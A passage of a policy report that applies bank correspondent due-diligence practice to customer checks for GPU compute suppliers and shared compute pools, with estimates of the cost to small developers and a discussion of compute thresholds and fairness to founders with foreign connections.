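Under the *Guidance on Correspondent Banking Services* (2016) from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the large bank has to understand the small bank's business, reputation and supervision, and assess its controls against money laundering. It does not have to check every customer of the small bank. It then monitors the payments, and if one looks unusual, it asks the small bank about that payment and sometimes about the customer behind it.

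The standard is stricter when the small bank's customers can use the account themselves. The large bank must then be satisfied that the small bank has checked those customers, according to CFATF, FATF's Caribbean counterpart. A compute pool is similar because its members run their own jobs on the supplier's machines.

FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, also covers "nested" accounts, in which a foreign bank lets other banks use its account. A US bank must find out whether some higher-risk foreign banks do this. If the shares of such a foreign bank are not publicly traded, the US bank must also identify anyone who controls 10% or more of a class of them. Signs of nesting include payments involving countries where the foreign bank has no known business, and volumes well above what the US bank expected. If a US bank cannot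 complete its checks, it needs procedures for deciding when to refuse, suspend, report or close the account.

Compute suppliers could copy much of this, but they start with less information. An international payment normally includes the payer's and recipient's names, while a pool's bill shows only how many GPU-hours the whole pool used.

### A separate account and meter for each member

If each member of a pool has a separate account, as on Y Combinator's cluster, the supplier can meter and suspend members individually. But the supplier has to set up the accounts, and the pool operator has to assign every job to the right one.

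This fails if members share a login or let someone else use theirs. Morrison Foerster recommends logs of who connected, when and from where, which can help detect such sharing. On bare metal, the supplier may be able to meter only whole servers, in which case it has to rely on the operator's scheduler records. It can check that the members' GPU-hours add up to the pool's total, but this check would not detect whether the operator had recorded one member's hours under another's name.

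Separate accounts also do not show which members belong to the same company. To track this, the supplier or operator has to record each member's ultimate parent and add up the GPUs of all customers with that parent. The scheduler can then enforce a limit before anyone exceeds it.

In the earlier example of a pool with 2,048 H100s, a sister company of one startup rented 512 H100s directly from the same neocloud. Together the two companies can use 757 H100s without exceeding the export rule's limit, so the scheduler would have to cap the startup at 245, slightly below its normal share of 256. Writing the cap into the membership agreement would also satisfy the stricter readings of the rule, because the startup would then have no right to use more. To be safe, the operator could apply one cap to all members with restricted parents, but any cap depends on accurate ownership records.

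### Passing ownership checks down the chain

National Law Review describes the checks in the November 2026 export rule as two layers deep, because a chip seller has to ask a data center how it screens its own customers. A pool adds a third layer. Its operator has to collect the names of each member's shareholders, directors and parent company, and the data center has to check that the operator does this properly. This gives the supplier information about users it has never dealt with directly.

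An error at the bottom of the chain can pass through every layer, since each company relies on the one below. Ownership can also change after the check, so members should have to report changes and confirm their details regularly.

Resellers may refuse to share customer names. i2Coalition, the trade group that opposed the 2024 US customer identification proposal, argued that a reseller's customer list is a valuable asset and that handing it to the supplier would cause commercial harm. Under a compromise used by banks, the reseller would explain how it checks its customers, and the supplier would ask for a name only when it had a question about a particular user. An outside auditor could also inspect the full list without giving it to the supplier.

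Someone also has to decide which companies count as resellers. i2Coalition suggested that a company is not a reseller if its customers cannot run their own software on the servers. Under that test, a startup that sells a chatbot would not have to check its users as if they were renting compute, but a startup that lets customers train their own models would have to check them.

### Contracts: resale, audits and suspension

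Limiting resale closes the gap that subleases leave in these checks. Katten advises data centers to write contracts that prohibit resale and use by restricted companies, and that reserve the right to audit, suspend and terminate customers. It also suggests asking customers what they will use the compute for, including any model training.

A ban on resale is easy to write but hard to enforce, because a subtenant uses the same machines as the original customer. Some startups would also have a strong reason to break it. Under a ban, the team that needed 120 GPUs for two months but had to sign for a year would pay about $2.06 million for the ten idle months. A better rule would allow subleases if the supplier approves the subtenant and gives it a separate account.

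Audit rights let the supplier check the operator's records against its promises. Audits take staff time on both sides, and the supplier may be reluctant to challenge a large customer. They also reveal little if the operator kept no records, so the contract should specify which records the operator must keep and for how long.

The contract could require the operator to suspend a member within an hour of the supplier's request, and let the supplier stop the whole pool only if the operator fails to do so. A few minutes' warning before the pool stops would usually let the other members' training jobs save their progress. The contract should also require a refund for any member suspended by mistake, since otherwise the supplier has little financial reason to investigate quickly.

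### Letting the operator do the checks

In delegated vetting, the operator checks its members and the supplier tests some of the results. The Bureau of Industry and Security already delegates vetting in its January 2026 rule on selling H200-class chips to China and Macau. The company that receives the chips must use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access.

US bank examiners also work with samples. The FFIEC tells them to select some of a bank's accounts for foreign institutions and see whether the bank checked those accounts properly.

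Checking a random sample of users is better for testing the operator than for finding a particular user. If one of a pool's sixteen members has hidden its parent company, a random sample of four has only a 25% chance of including it, so the supplier might as well check all sixteen. But if a reseller failed to check 20 of its 1,000 clients properly, a random sample of 100 files has an 88% chance of including at least one of those 20. The supplier has to choose the sample itself and can still miss a deception that also fooled the reseller.

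### What bank checks catch

The best evidence that bank checks are useful comes from investigators. In *Fighting Money Laundering with the Bank Secrecy Act*, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that more than 72% of staff at the six federal law enforcement agencies it surveyed had used banks' reports to find new suspects or expand investigations between 2015 and 2018. The survey did not measure how much crime the checks prevented.

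Most alerts don't result in a report. Napier AI, which sells monitoring software, cites a GAO example of a bank that reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and reported nine, or about 0.1%. Even those nine were only suspected crimes. A compute supplier that suspended a customer after every alert would therefore do more harm than good.

The evidence for cloud computing is even weaker. i2Coalition cites a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee, which concluded that identity checks on foreign cloud customers were unlikely to reduce abuse. The committee expected attackers to buy stolen identities, but it had seen no rigorous studies comparing the options. Its report was about hackers who need a few servers, so the conclusion may not apply to large GPU orders, which are harder to place under a false name.

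### What the checks cost, and who loses service

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Small banks spend a larger share of their budgets on compliance. GAO studied 11 banks and credit unions and found that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks, but less than 1% at each of the three largest. In a 2017 survey reported by Banking Exchange, complying with all types of regulation took almost 10% of non-interest expenses at the smallest banks and 5% at the largest.

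Some banks avoid the cost of checks by refusing customers. In GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019), 40 of 86 banks that served money transmitters (companies that send money for others) said that between 2014 and 2016 they had closed at least one transmitter's account for reasons related to money laundering. An earlier GAO report found that money-laundering risk also appeared to contribute to reduced access to banking near the US border with Mexico.

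FATF calls it "de-risking" when banks drop whole countries or types of customer instead of managing the risk. It says the causes include low profits, fines and confusion about whether banks had to check their customers' customers. It also warns that de-risking can push payments into less regulated channels, where authorities see less of them.

Small GPU orders could have the same problem. The Commerce Department estimated that each check under its 2024 proposal would take 20 minutes and cost $39. i2Coalition called this unrealistic and pointed to a survey in which banks spent $500–4,500 and 31 to 210 days on a review. The banks' reviews are probably more thorough than most GPU rentals would need, so the true cost may be somewhere in between.

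The table compares these estimates with a neocloud's profit, using the March 2026 one-year H100 price of $2.35 per GPU-hour and the 14.8% pretax margin in SemiAnalysis's model.

| Order | Rent | Profit before the check | Share of profit at $39 | Share at $500 | Share at $4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s for a month | $13,700 | $2,030 | 2% | 25% | 222% |
| 120 H100s for two months | $412,000 | $61,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7% |

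A neocloud can easily afford even the most expensive check for the larger order. On an order for one server, it would lose money unless the customer stayed for several months or paid for the check. Short contracts probably have a smaller margin than the one used here, which makes small orders even less attractive.

### A small developer's share

A developer that only rents GPUs mainly has to spend time gathering documents, which Egan and Heim expect most companies to have ready because their banks ask for the same information. It does not have to run a program for checking customers, but a developer that sublets GPUs, or a pool operator, may have to.

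Suppose the program costs $50,000 a year. For a developer that spends $400,000 a year on compute, that is 12.5% of the compute budget. If sixteen such developers split the cost of one program equally, each pays $3,125, or about 0.8%.

These figures are illustrative, but $50,000 is plausible. The Commerce Department estimated that a provider would spend 330 hours a year on its program, which comes to about $38,600 at the hourly rate implied by the department's $39 estimate. A member of i2Coalition gave a much higher estimate, calculating that a smaller provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program, or $200,000 a year if spread over five years.

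| Assumed annual cost | Share of budget for one developer alone | Share for each of sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| $50,000, plus $4,500 to check each developer | 13.6% | 1.9% |
| $200,000 | 50% | 3.1% |

Sharing reduces only the fixed cost of compliance, since someone still has to check each member. In the earlier example of a pool whose members' demands had a correlation of 0.5, the saving after the operator's fee was less than 3%, so a compliance cost of even 1.9% would use up most of it. Members whose demands were less correlated would still save a lot.

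### The dispute over thresholds

The simplest way to protect small developers is to exempt small purchases. Egan and Heim argue that a high threshold would work well because most customers use either far less compute than the leading models need or far more. Thorough checks would then apply to a few companies that can afford them. i2Coalition also wanted any standards to account for how much computing power a service provides.

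The main objection to a threshold based on GPT-4's training compute is that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, so the threshold would eventually miss new models with the same abilities. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 15 times as much compute as Arcee's Trinity Large. If the compute needed halves every year, a run of Arcee's size could match GPT-4 about four years after GPT-4's release, or by early 2027. If it falls to a third every year, this takes about two and a half years, and if it falls to a sixth, about a year and a half.

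That would not necessarily make the threshold too high. Egan and Heim point out that society may also get better at managing the risks, which would justify raising the threshold. GPT-4's abilities are much less worrying once many people have access to stronger models. The threshold should depend on which abilities could cause serious harm, and these may require more or less compute than GPT-4 did.

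Another objection is that small purchases can add up. At 40% of full speed, eight H100s perform about 8.3 × 10^21 operations in a month, so about 157 month-long rentals of this size would provide as much compute as Trinity Large needed. Training one model across them would be hard to hide, but a developer could use separate servers to generate synthetic training data or test many versions of a model. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, and some of this work is easy to divide.

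A threshold also misses customers who fine-tune a capable open model on one server. A threshold low enough to catch such jobs would also cover almost every small developer.

Egan and Heim suggest light checks for all customers and thorough ones above the threshold. The legal basis for light checks on foreign customers still exists, since a 2026 Federal Register notice extended the national emergency behind the 2021 order for another year. A supplier could also add up GPU-hours by parent company, including those of customers below the threshold. The main extra work would be identifying each customer's parent. Counting this way would catch most purchases that together exceed the threshold at one supplier, and would still spare small developers the expense of thorough checks.

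### Refused founders and protected incumbents

Customer checks can be unfair to founders with foreign connections. Jones Day reads the November 2026 rule as covering companies owned or controlled by individuals in China or another restricted country. Under that reading, a Berlin startup whose majority owner lives in Shanghai could count as restricted. A cautious supplier might also refuse a startup whose Chinese owner lives in Berlin.

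Egan and Heim's proposed signs of high risk could make this worse. They include a board with significant ties to a country of concern, directors who currently work with its research institutions, and large data transfers to or from that country. These signs could help uncover a front company, but they also fit many ordinary startups founded by immigrant researchers. Akin (2024) notes that the 2024 proposal would have let the Commerce Department restrict cloud accounts for a whole foreign jurisdiction if it had reasonable grounds to link that jurisdiction to cyberattacks.

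There appear to be no published figures on how many founders GPU suppliers have refused for such reasons. Banking regulators have faced the same problem, and FFIEC's *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* encourages banks to manage the risk of each relationship instead of refusing whole categories of customer. A compute supplier could do the same by basing its decision on who controls the company, telling the founders why it refused them and letting them correct mistakes. It might have to withhold some details if it suspected a crime.

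Strict rules can also help the largest suppliers. If a program costs $200,000 a year, a neocloud with 100 customers pays $2,000 per customer, while one with 8,000 customers pays $25. i2Coalition also says that smaller providers lack the legal staff to interpret vague rules, and that the 2024 proposal carried civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. Microsoft has called for customer checks on advanced AI compute. It may want to reduce the risks, but it could also afford the checks more easily than its smaller competitors. If small neoclouds stopped serving small customers, those customers would have to pay the hyperscalers' higher prices or go without.

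If small suppliers were exempt, customers who wanted to avoid checks would go to them. i2Coalition asked for safe harbors, rules that protect a supplier from penalties if it follows specified steps. These would help small suppliers most, since they could follow a standard procedure instead of paying lawyers to design one.

Suppliers could also accept a check that another supplier or a pool operator had already done. A startup that rents from five companies would then go through one $500 check instead of five, saving $2,000. But all five suppliers would rely on the same result, even if it was wrong. The startup would therefore need a quick way to appeal a mistaken refusal, and each supplier would still have to watch for unusual use in case the check had approved the wrong customer.
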